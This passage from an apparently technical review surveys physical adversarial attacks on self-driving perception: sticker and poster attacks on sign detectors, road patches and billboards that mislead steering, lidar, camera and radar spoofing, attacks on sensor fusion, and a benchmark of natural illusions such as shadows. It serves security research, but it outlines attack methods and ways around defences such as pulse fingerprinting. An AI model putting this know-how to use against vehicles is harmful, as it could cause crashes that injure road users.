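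Here $x$ is the original image or surface, $x'$ the altered one, $P$ the model's probability for the attacker's chosen class $y^*$, and $d$ a measure of visible difference. If $T$ contains only the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary targeted attack. Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so at each step the algorithm draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and follows the mean. Metzen and colleagues averaged gradients in the same way for universal perturbations, but over different street scenes instead of views of one object.

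The method needs a derivative for every transformation, including the rendering of a solid object. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of the colors at points on the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. The rendering is then $Mx+b$, where $x$ is the surface pattern, and its derivative is $M$.

Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 flat images under 1,000 random transformations each, and the classifier chose the attacker's class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated solid objects the average was 83.4%, though the attack did much worse on some of them. They also 3D-printed a toy turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. The attack worked less often on the baseball, which the classifier labelled as espresso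 in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

Robustness has a price, because a wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation.

### The 2017 dispute

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that printed perturbations posed little danger to self-driving cars. The argument goes like this:

- The camera on a moving car records a sign from many distances and angles.
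- A perturbation misleads the model from only a narrow range of them.
- The car can take a majority vote over recent frames.

So the car would recognise the sign in time to stop.

Lu and colleagues altered pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks, none of which accounted for changes in viewpoint. They printed the pictures and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO, a widely used detector, found 29% of the signs altered by the iterative gradient-sign attack, compared with 65% of clean signs. At 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had lost its effect. But the detector also missed most of the clean signs at that distance, so this is a weak test. One set of signs, altered to mislead a classifier, worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation has some distance at which it works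 best.

They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise treated altered and clean signs much the same.

These experiments support the claim about narrow ranges only for attacks that ignore changes of view. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might do better, and asked whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. The turtle was one such example.

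Eykholt and colleagues gave another, with an attack on road signs called RP2. It searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to chosen areas of the sign, which can be shaped to look like graffiti. The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The last term is the average loss over images $x_i$ of the sign, where $T_i$ rotates and scales the perturbation to match each view. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their views, but Eykholt and colleagues also used real photographs because simulation can miss physical effects.

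Black and white stickers designed to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit succeeded in all 15 combinations of angle and distance (5 to 40 feet), and in 84.8% of frames sampled from a moving car. A second classifier read a stickered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 87.5% of drive-by frames.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and his co-workers ran the RP2 videos through the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. They objected that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a classifier, which takes an image already cropped to the sign. Cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign first, its boxes rarely fit exactly, and it also uses the surroundings.

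The point about cropping was a good one, because Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the frames by hand, and the sticker attack's success rate against the first classifier fell to 70% when they cropped semi-randomly instead. But rerunning the videos tested whether the attack transferred to a detector, since nobody had computed those stickers for one.

Lu and colleagues also doubted on theoretical grounds that one printed pattern could keep fooling a network as two viewing angles and the distance vary. Adversarial images must be rare, or classifiers would do badly on ordinary test images. For one pattern to work across all those views, the network's errors would have to form a connected three-dimensional sheet of images that follows the geometry of viewing, and they saw no obvious reason for that. Training on many views of each object might explain it, but they thought cropping was a simpler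 explanation.

It turned out to be the wrong one within two months, when three members of the same group described physical objects that misled both detectors, though only with large perturbations, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) then adapted RP2 to YOLO v2, which divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each. Hiding a sign therefore means suppressing it in all 1,805 boxes. At each step, the adapted attack lowers the highest "stop sign" probability found in any box. It also moves and rotates the sign at random during the search, because early patterns failed when the sign appeared elsewhere in the picture.

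The detector missed the sign in these shares of video frames, recorded from 30 feet inwards:

| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The Faster R-CNN results show that the attack transfers, but that version of the detector reported a sign only when it was at least 80% confident, so an attack could succeed by lowering its confidence to slightly below that threshold. The rates also count every missed frame, including any the detector would have missed with a clean sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly, using expectation over transformation.

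The claim that a perturbation works only from a narrow range of views was wrong. Cameras do record a sign from many views, but attackers now account for this when they search for a perturbation. The replies left majority voting largely untested, because they measured single frames and didn't run a whole driving system.

Another part of Lu and colleagues' argument still holds, because they were disputing a threat from changes that people would hardly notice, and the patterns that beat detectors were plainly visible. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to human eyes, which doesn't fit most of the physical attacks.

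### Longer distances and real roads

*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the range of sign attacks to 25 metres. Its attack, now known as SIB, worked at angles up to 60 degrees and had two versions. The hiding attack used stickers on a stop sign, and the appearing attack used a poster that a detector mistakes for a stop sign.

To hide a stop sign, the search optimises a pattern that both lowers the detector's final score and disturbs the features computed in its hidden layers. Adding the hidden-layer objective raised the average success rate against YOLO v3 from 53% to 60%, viewed head-on from 5 to 25 metres. Realistic backgrounds had a larger effect, raising the rate from 31% to 53% when the search placed the sign on a pole beside roads instead of on random backgrounds. Detectors evidently learn where stop signs usually stand, so a sign in its usual place is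 harder to hide.

The same effect makes indoor tests flattering. The 92.4% in the paper's abstract comes from indoors, and the corresponding outdoor figure is 53%.

For the appearing attack, Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another. The camera captures the whole poster from far away, and from nearby the centre alone is enough to trigger the part of the detector that handles small objects.

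The hiding attack worked in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a nearby sign is easier to detect. The appearing attack, by contrast, worked best close up. The success rate at each distance matters more than the overall average, because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres just to brake and cannot stop in time if it doesn't detect a hidden stop sign until 8 metres away.

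Zhao and colleagues then drove past the patterns while a phone recorded from inside the car. At 30 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads. The appearing attack succeeded in 76% and 78%, respectively.

A car might resist these attacks by taking a vote over many frames. Zhao and colleagues looked for the best run of 100 consecutive frames beyond 10 metres, and outdoors most patterns misled YOLO v3 in at least 93% of them. The outdoor hiding video has 963 frames for an approach of about 24 metres, which is roughly walking pace, so 100 frames last 3.3 seconds but cover only about 2.5 metres of road. A car at 30 km/h would cover nearly 28 metres in the same time. The result shows that an attack can defeat a vote taken at one distance, but not that it can defeat one taken over a whole approach.

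Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) reported the highest success rates in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, with an attack called FTE. They added blur and loss of resolution to the simulated transformations, to imitate a camera in a moving car, and attacked YOLO v5 trained on Chinese road signs. Driving at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, they hid a 40 km/h sign from the detector in 96.5% of frames and made the detector read it as a 60 in 92.9%. An appearing attack succeeded in 60.5%. At night, reflected light made the 40-to-60 attack nearly fail within 10 metres, and beyond 25 metres the appearing attack nearly failed even by day.

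They also played the patterns to detectors for which they had not computed them:

| Goal | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Any wrong label | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| One chosen wrong label | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Make a sign appear | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the pattern to erasing a sign's features being easier than imitating another sign's. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. Outdoors, their YOLO v3 hiding patterns mostly transferred at rates under 20%, while their appearing pattern reached about 50% on three other detectors. They suspected that some detectors detect stop signs very readily, which makes the signs easy to fake and hard to hide. Both explanations are plausible, and together they suggest that the target detector matters at least as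 much as the kind of attack.

Jia and colleagues drove a 2021 production car past two of their signs. The car normally displays the speed limit after passing a sign, but it failed to show the 40. The missing number did not change how the car drove. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already targeted a commercial car's sign recognition, and other researchers retested sign attacks on commercial systems in 2025. Researchers are also still developing new attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) bases its attack on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions.

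### Black lines on a simulated road

Patterns on or beside the road can affect steering. For these attacks, a frame-by-frame success rate is even less informative, because each steering error changes the next image.

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and tested two end-to-end models in closed loop, with each model driving the car over the lines. The lines look rather like skid marks, and few human drivers would pay them any attention.

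The attack uses no gradients. It tries a pattern, runs the simulation for 20 to 40 seconds, scores the result and tries another. With two freely placed lines, checking every combination on a grid would take 12,960 runs, or about 45 days for one scenario by their estimate. Boloor and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the next pattern $\delta$ with the highest expected improvement,

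$$u(\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f(\delta)-y_{\max})\big],$$

where $f(\delta)$ is the predicted score of the new pattern and $y_{\max}$ the best score yet. This favours patterns that resemble past successes and patterns about which the statistical model is still unsure.

Adding up the steering angles was a poor score on straight roads. The driving model swerved and then steered back, so left and right cancelled and a dangerous swerve scored about the same as no swerve. Adding up the absolute differences in steering angle from an unattacked run fixed this. With that score, 95.2% of 600 guided runs on right-hand bends included a collision, compared with 7.5% on straight roads. On left-hand bends there were no collisions, but the car entered the opposite lane in 99.8% of runs.

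These rates cover only the patterns that the search chose after trying 400 random ones, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous a random line would be. They also come from a 2018-era driving model in one simulator. Boloor and colleagues traced which image features had driven the network's output and found signs that it steered left because it partly mistook the lines for the kerb or barrier typical of a left turn.

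Making the car take a different route at an intersection without crashing was much harder. The highest success rate was 25.9%, for making it go straight instead of turning right, and no pattern made it turn left instead of going straight.

### The dirty road patch

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) targets automated lane centring, the driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Researchers at Tencent had earlier used white stickers to make a Tesla follow false lane lines on a stretch of road without real ones. The attack by Sato and colleagues is designed to work where real lines are present, and uses a patch that looks like a dirty road repair.

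They count an attack as successful only if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds; a wrongly detected lane line is not enough. On a highway, leaving the lane takes a sideways shift of 0.735 metres. Drivers need an average of 2.5 seconds to react to a road hazard, so even an attentive driver would usually be too late.

A single misleading frame barely moves the car. The attacked system, openpilot, limits how fast the steering angle can change, to 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. However wrong the output is, the steering can turn by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame, which moves a car travelling at 45 mph sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres. The errors therefore have to add up over many frames. But once the car starts to drift, the camera records the patch from a new position, and a pattern computed for the original path may no longer work.

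Sato and colleagues therefore built the drift into the search. They used a model of the car's motion to predict where each steering error would take it, then transformed the recorded road images to show the view from that position. The controller that turns lane lines into steering has no usable derivative, so they replaced it with a smooth substitute objective that bends the detected lane lines to one side. The patch uses only grey tones darker than the real lane lines, which it leaves unchanged.

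In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, and the car left its lane after 0.9 seconds on average. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

Sato and colleagues then tested a real car with automatic emergency braking switched on, and it hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials. They injected the attack's recorded effect into the car's system instead of laying a patch on the road. The trials are good evidence that the rest of the car would not have prevented the crash, but they don't show that a printed patch on a real road would mislead the car's camera at speed.

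The result applies to openpilot's older, lane-based design. A patch might still mislead a newer model, but an attacker would have to compute it against the predicted path.

### Billboards

A billboard is large, legal to rent and in view for several seconds. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) used one to test end-to-end steering models such as DAVE-2 in *DeepBillboard*. They took video of a car passing a billboard and searched for one image that pushes the steering the wrong way in as many frames as possible. The search optimises over all the frames together because the best pattern for a distant view may work poorly close up.

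They report the average steering error and the share of frames in which the error exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from how far off course an error would take the car:

$$\text{distance off track} = v\cdot i\cdot\sin(\alpha'-\alpha),$$

where $v$ is the speed, $i$ the time between decisions, and $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ the correct and misled angles. At 40 mph, an error of 16.24 degrees would put the car a metre off track in 0.2 seconds.

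With real billboards, the average error ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees across cases. Digitally altered images produced errors of up to 41.93 degrees.

These are errors in the model's output, measured frame by frame in an open-loop test. The formula also assumes the car turns instantly. Under the steering limit that Sato and colleagues describe, a 16-degree change would take about 0.65 seconds, more than three times the 0.2 seconds in the example. A billboard that misleads a model for several seconds could still cause a crash, but we can't tell from the angle alone how far the car would move, or whether it would correct itself as Boloor's simulated car sometimes did.

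*PhysGAN* (2019) has the same aim and uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The result is a single example meant to mislead the steering model along the entire trajectory. A later method, DeepManeuver, runs a driving simulation while it computes the pattern, so each new view reflects the steering errors the pattern has already caused. This makes its treatment of billboards closer to Sato's treatment of the road patch.

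For the newest planners the evidence is still mostly digital: Bouzidi and colleagues tested their patches only on recorded drives.

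## False signals sent to lidar, cameras and radar

A sensor attack corrupts the measurement itself, whereas a camera records a stickered stop sign accurately and the model then misreads it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines spoofing, the most common kind of sensor attack, as the injection of a deceptive physical signal into a sensor. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a perfect model would still make the mistake. It would read the stickered sign correctly, but it would still brake for an obstacle that exists only in the lidar data. By this test, a phantom image projected onto the road is not a sensor attack, because the camera records it accurately.

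### How false returns change a lidar scan

A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. If the echo takes a time $\Delta t$ to arrive, the object is at a distance

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away, and each nanosecond of error moves the point by 15 centimetres. Repeating this in many directions gives a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surroundings.

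An attacker can replace the real echo by firing a stronger pulse into the receiver. This changes only the measured time, so the point moves nearer or further along the line the lidar was scanning, not sideways. Lidar researchers call making an object appear "injection" and hiding one "removal". To inject a car, the attacker has to time the pulses so that the points form the surface of a car. Removing a car is easier because its points can go almost anywhere else. The attacker can scatter them at random or move them so close to the lidar that it discards them, as most lidars do with points at very short distances.

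False lidar pulses arrive through the same channel as real echoes. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that the attacker therefore doesn't have to touch the sensor or break into the vehicle's computer.

### From ten false points to a whole car

The earliest lidar attack, described in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015), sent the lidar's own pulses back to it. Relaying a pulse can only delay it, so the false points could never appear closer than the attacker. In later attacks, the attacker predicts when the lidar will fire next and times a pulse to imitate a nearer object, which requires a predictable scan pattern. The first of these attacks, in 2017, controlled only about ten points.

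Cao and colleagues wanted to put a fake obstacle just in front of the victim's car. A real car there produces about 2,000 lidar points across 15 degrees, but they could inject only about 60. They therefore also attacked the detector, optimising the arrangement of those points so that its neural network would report an obstacle. The attack combined a sensor attack with an adversarial example. By 2020, a team that included three of the same researchers could inject 200 points and no longer needed access to the detector's internals.

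*You Can't See Me* (2022) presented an attack that removes real objects from lidar data. It moves around 4,000 points into the zone that the lidar discards, which is enough to hide a pedestrian, and needs no knowledge of the detector. The demonstrations covered only distances up to 10 metres and speeds up to 5 km/h.

### What newer lidars resist

Almost all of this work used one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to imitate a complete nearby car. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector.

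However, the VLP-16 was the only lidar on which they could draw a chosen shape precisely. Another old model fires two lasers at once, so false points come in pairs at equal distances. Newer lidars have two features that get in the way, both of which manufacturers added to stop lidars interfering with each other:

- Timing randomisation varies the moment of each pulse, so the attacker can't predict it. Depending on the lidar, this typically throws false points off by anything from 1.5 to 110 metres.
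- Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs and accepts only echoes with the right gap between them.

For removal, the attacker can do without prediction by flooding the lidar with pulses faster than it fires, so that every measurement in that direction catches one. Real echoes then turn into random points. With this method, Sato and colleagues made five parked cars disappear from the output of Apollo's detector for over ten seconds. They also simulated the attack on a car running Apollo, which drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. The last column below gives the collisions when the attack began 18 metres away:

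| Lidar | Protection | Points injected | Points removed by flooding | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 | 10 of 10 |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 | 10 of 10 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 0 of 10 |

When the attack began only 10 metres away, it caused at most one collision in ten, presumably because the car was already braking.

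Fingerprinting did well here, although the attack still hid the car from individual detectors in up to 32% of cases. Sato and colleagues suspect that the attack didn't remove enough points to defeat object tracking, which follows objects from frame to frame. Stronger fingerprints are hard to build. Eye-safety rules cap the laser's power, so splitting one pulse into four would roughly halve the lidar's range.

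Timing randomisation protects some detectors against injection much better than others, depending on their training data. In simulated attacks on one detector design, randomisation cut the average success rate from 100% to 16% when the detector was trained on Waymo's data, but left it at 100% when the detector was trained on nuScenes, another public driving dataset. The nuScenes version recognises a car from as few as ten points, so scattered false points can easily make it detect a car that isn't there. This sensitivity also makes real cars harder to hide from it.

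Sato and colleagues recommend as much randomisation as possible, but not all of their results support this. With the version trained on a third dataset, KITTI, injection succeeded 2% of the time at the smallest level of randomisation and 60% at the largest. They counted any detected box that overlapped the intended position as a success, so widely scattered points may have triggered a detection there by chance.

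### Cars at 60 km/h

A lidar on the roof of an approaching car is much harder to hit than one on a laboratory bench. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside system that finds and follows the lidar from 110 metres away. It also describes a removal attack that uses partial knowledge of the lidar's scan timing to overcome fingerprinting. In a stationary test, the attack hid a car 12 metres from an XT32 lidar with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. Fingerprinting had prevented every simulated collision in the earlier study, but it no longer looks sufficient.

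For the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, along with the miss rate without an attack, calculated from the detection rates that Sato and colleagues report:

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon (randomised timing), attack | No attack | Hesai AT128 (fingerprinting), attack | No attack |
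|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon result, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, the car's braking distance at that speed. Higher speeds didn't weaken the attack.

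The AT128 result is convincing only beyond 30 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the 50% at that range isn't evidence that the attack worked. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their receiver sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's pulses.

These were open-loop tests, since a human was driving. The closed-loop tests used a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it drove into the car at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there and remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

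Autoware found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a neural network. The attack fits the definition of a sensor attack because the data itself was false, and a different algorithm would have received the same false points. But the vehicle used an old lidar, the VLP-32c, and no test in the study combined high speed, a newer lidar and automated driving. The researchers think a high-speed crash is very likely to be feasible. That seems a reasonable inference for a car that relies on a similar lidar alone, on the flat, straight road their aiming system needs. They couldn't test the lidars that Waymo makes for itself, which may have their own protections.

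Lidar attacks can also mislead a vehicle about its own position, which many vehicles work out by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) injects shapes that disrupt this matching even in cities, where plenty of real features usually keep it accurate. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang et al., 2025) uses electromagnetic interference instead of a laser to disturb a lidar's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts.

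### Cameras, films and mirrors

The crudest attack on a camera is to blind it with a bright light. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes this as impractical with an LED, which has to be within a few metres and works only in the dark. Subtler attacks create a misleading image inside the camera. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes attacks that project patterns into the lens, using lens flare and automatic exposure to create or alter objects in the image. *Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed laser that disrupts object detection without constant adjustment.

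An attacker can also change the path of light before it reaches the sensor. *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, by Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, describes covering a lidar or camera with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. According to the abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the team tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees significantly disrupted camera-based lane detection and lidar odometry, which estimates the vehicle's movement from successive scans. This could send the vehicle into the opposite lane.

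Object detectors remained almost as confident as before. A pedestrian seen through the film still looks like a pedestrian, but one who is 30 metres straight ahead appears about 10 metres to the side. Checking only for blurred images or low confidence would probably miss the attack.

Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to stick the film on the sensor, but adds that both sensors are accessible from outside the car. This is much harder than putting a sticker on a public sign, but easier than breaking into the camera feed. Accidental damage might have a similar effect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies how scratches on a lens affect distance estimates.

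Mirrors are a borderline case under this definition. A lidar pulse that bounces off a mirror returns after the correct time, but the lidar calculates the point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it puts the point in the wrong place. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create phantom obstacles and to hide real ones. On a vehicle running Autoware, the resulting errors passed through planning and control and triggered emergency braking.

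### Radar

Automotive radar usually sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference $\Delta f$ between the two gives the distance, $d = c\,\Delta f/(2S)$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises. An attacker who returns a copy of the wave with a shifted frequency therefore changes the measured distance. Radar also measures speed, so a convincing false object needs a speed that matches its changing distance.

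Researchers demonstrated contactless attacks on vehicle radar and ultrasonic sensors in 2016 and a low-cost distance-spoofing attack on radar in 2019. Lidar has since received far more attention, perhaps because robotaxis depend on it heavily.

### Does combining sensors solve the problem?

Most automated vehicles combine data from several sensors, which is called sensor fusion. If a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in one frame out of 100, and their errors are independent, both miss the pedestrian in only one frame out of 10,000. The security argument for fusion similarly assumes that an attacker does not, or cannot, attack all the sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption explicitly.

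Even if the premise holds, the protection depends on how the system combines its two sensors. If it reports an object whenever either sensor detects one, an attacker has to fool both to hide a car, but only one to make the system report a car that isn't there. If it requires both sensors to agree, the reverse is true. Real systems weigh evidence in more complicated ways, but with only two sensors there is no majority to overrule the one under attack.

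Fusing camera and lidar data stops simple injection, because a false car in the lidar data has no match in the camera image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) confirms this, then shows that the frustum attack can bypass this defence without tampering with the camera. Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead, and the attacker injects false lidar points 15 metres ahead on the same line of sight. The camera detects a car in that direction but judges distance poorly, so the fusion system may match the car in the image to the false points. All eight algorithms tested were vulnerable, including ones that fuse camera and lidar data.

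The measurements on newer lidars weaken this result considerably. The frustum attack requires the attacker to place points at a chosen distance, and timing randomisation largely prevents that.

Cao, Wang and colleagues developed MSF-ADV, a method that computes the shape of a solid object so that neither camera-based nor lidar-based detection finds it. The shape changes both the pixels and the lidar points, so one object misleads both detectors. Because the sensors record the object accurately, this isn't a sensor attack, and better lidar timing doesn't help. Finding the shape is difficult because the sensing process and some of the features that lidar detectors use have no usable derivative.

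On real driving data, the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time against the fusion algorithms of Apollo and Autoware. In simulation, the vehicle hit the adversarial object every time. Objects computed for one fusion algorithm worked on another about 75% of the time. The objects were also 3D-printed and recorded with real sensors, but the collisions were only simulated.

Adding radar to lidar and cameras does not always prevent an attack, even though radar responds to different properties of an object. The abstract of *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, quoted in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that two small objects of the same type continuously hid a vehicle from a system with all three sensors, in experiments on a real-world testbed. Combining sensors may still protect against an attacker who has only a laser,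 and comparing them can help identify the one under attack.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also consider fusion far from sufficient. They argue that an attacker could aim a separate device at each lidar, but may not need to, because usually only one lidar scans any given area. Their crash test is weak evidence against combining different kinds of sensor, because they describe no camera or radar check on the vehicle's lidar detections. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on driving perception, goes further, arguing that attackers can exploit the redundancy itself. Its demonstration, which combines infrared and lidar spoofing, is a proof of concept in simulation.

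## Natural perturbations such as shadows, reflections and tire marks

A natural perturbation is a change in what a vehicle senses that no attacker caused. For example, a fence may cast a long shadow across the road, and a lane detector, a model that finds lane lines in camera images, may mark the shadow as a line. Such a shadow is also an environmental illusion, which is a natural perturbation that affects only part of the scene and resembles or hides something the model looks for. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for these illusions, and most of the measurements come from it and its 2026 successor.

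Snow, fog and motion blur are natural perturbations but not illusions, because they degrade the whole image. Blur reduces the information about every lane line, and a simple check of image quality might detect it. A fence shadow, by contrast, adds a false line to an image that stays sharp. Testers often add synthetic snow, fog and blur to recorded drives.

Natural illusions and attacks can look alike. The black lines that Boloor and colleagues painted on simulated roads look like skid marks, and the patch designed by Sato and colleagues looks like a dirty road repair. Attackers can also use light. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, mentions a flashlight that turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign, one of the examples in a survey of attacks on vehicle vision. An attacker chooses a shape for its effect on the model, while the shape of a fence's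 shadow has nothing to do with the model. A natural mark will therefore usually do less damage than a computed one of the same size, but natural marks are far more common.

### How LanEvil builds an illusion

LanEvil describes a scene as

$$\Phi = (\langle S, X\rangle, C), \qquad I = R(\Phi),$$

where $S$ is the set of fixed objects such as the road surface, $X$ the moving objects, $C$ the weather and lighting, and $R$ the process that turns the scene into a camera image $I$. To create an illusion, the tester changes one part of $\Phi$ and renders the image again. Because the change is made in a three-dimensional scene in the CARLA simulator, a tire mark stays in place on the road as the car approaches.

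The benchmark has 14 types of illusion:

| Category | What changes | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Fixed objects | Cracks, repairs, tire marks, guard rails |
| Traffic obstruction | Moving objects | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles |
| Shadow | Lighting | Shadows of streetlights, fences, rails, wires |
| Reflection | Weather and lighting | Reflections of sunlight, of streetlights, and from vehicles |

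Some of the most deceptive perturbations are bright patterns that resemble lane markings. Sunlight passing through a railing can cast lines on the road with nearly the colour and shape of lane paint. On a wet road at night, white and yellow streetlights produce reflections in the usual colours of lane markings.

Traffic obstruction fits the name "illusion" less well. A bus that covers a lane line doesn't imitate anything, and a detector may miss the line because it lacks the information to find it.

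Each type comes in five severity levels. The 94 scenes yield 90,292 images: 40,000 clean images for training and 50,292 for testing, with and without illusions. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept these images and added material for vision-language driving models. The new version, LanEvil++, has 1,596 clips of six frames each and 41,855 question-and-answer pairs according to the abstract, or 48,155 according to the data description. GPT-4o drafted the questions and people corrected them. They cover the general scene, objects, lanes, the behaviour of other road users, the reasons for it, and what the car should do. A clean clip and its altered version share the same questions, so any difference in score comes from the images.

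### Results by type of illusion

Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on the clean images and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy, the share of true lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels, and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted lanes that are correct) with recall (the share of real lanes found). A predicted lane is correct only if more than 85% of its points are. If a shadow reduces a lane's correct points from 88% to 84%, accuracy on that lane falls by four percentage points, but the whole lane counts as missed in the F1 score.

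On average, accuracy fell by 5.27 percentage points and F1 by 10.49. The table breaks this down by category, averaging the results for individual models. Its last column covers four vision-language models, whose answers ChatGPT graded by how well their meaning matched the expected answer:

| Category | Accuracy drop, lane detectors | F1 drop, lane detectors | Answer-score drop, vision-language models |
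|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Traffic obstruction | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Shadow | 7.2 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | 13.4 | 2.9 |

Zhang and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive illusion, which is true for accuracy. By F1, reflections are slightly worse.

The vision-language models lost only 2.03 points on average, and shadows hardly affected them. This doesn't show that they are more robust than lane detectors, because many of the questions concern weather, pedestrians or other vehicles, and a shadow across a lane line doesn't change those answers. The models may also have been familiar with the simulated scenes, since Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning them on LanEvil++, although they call its language part a test set only.

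### Results by lane detector

The seven detectors represent five ways of finding a lane:

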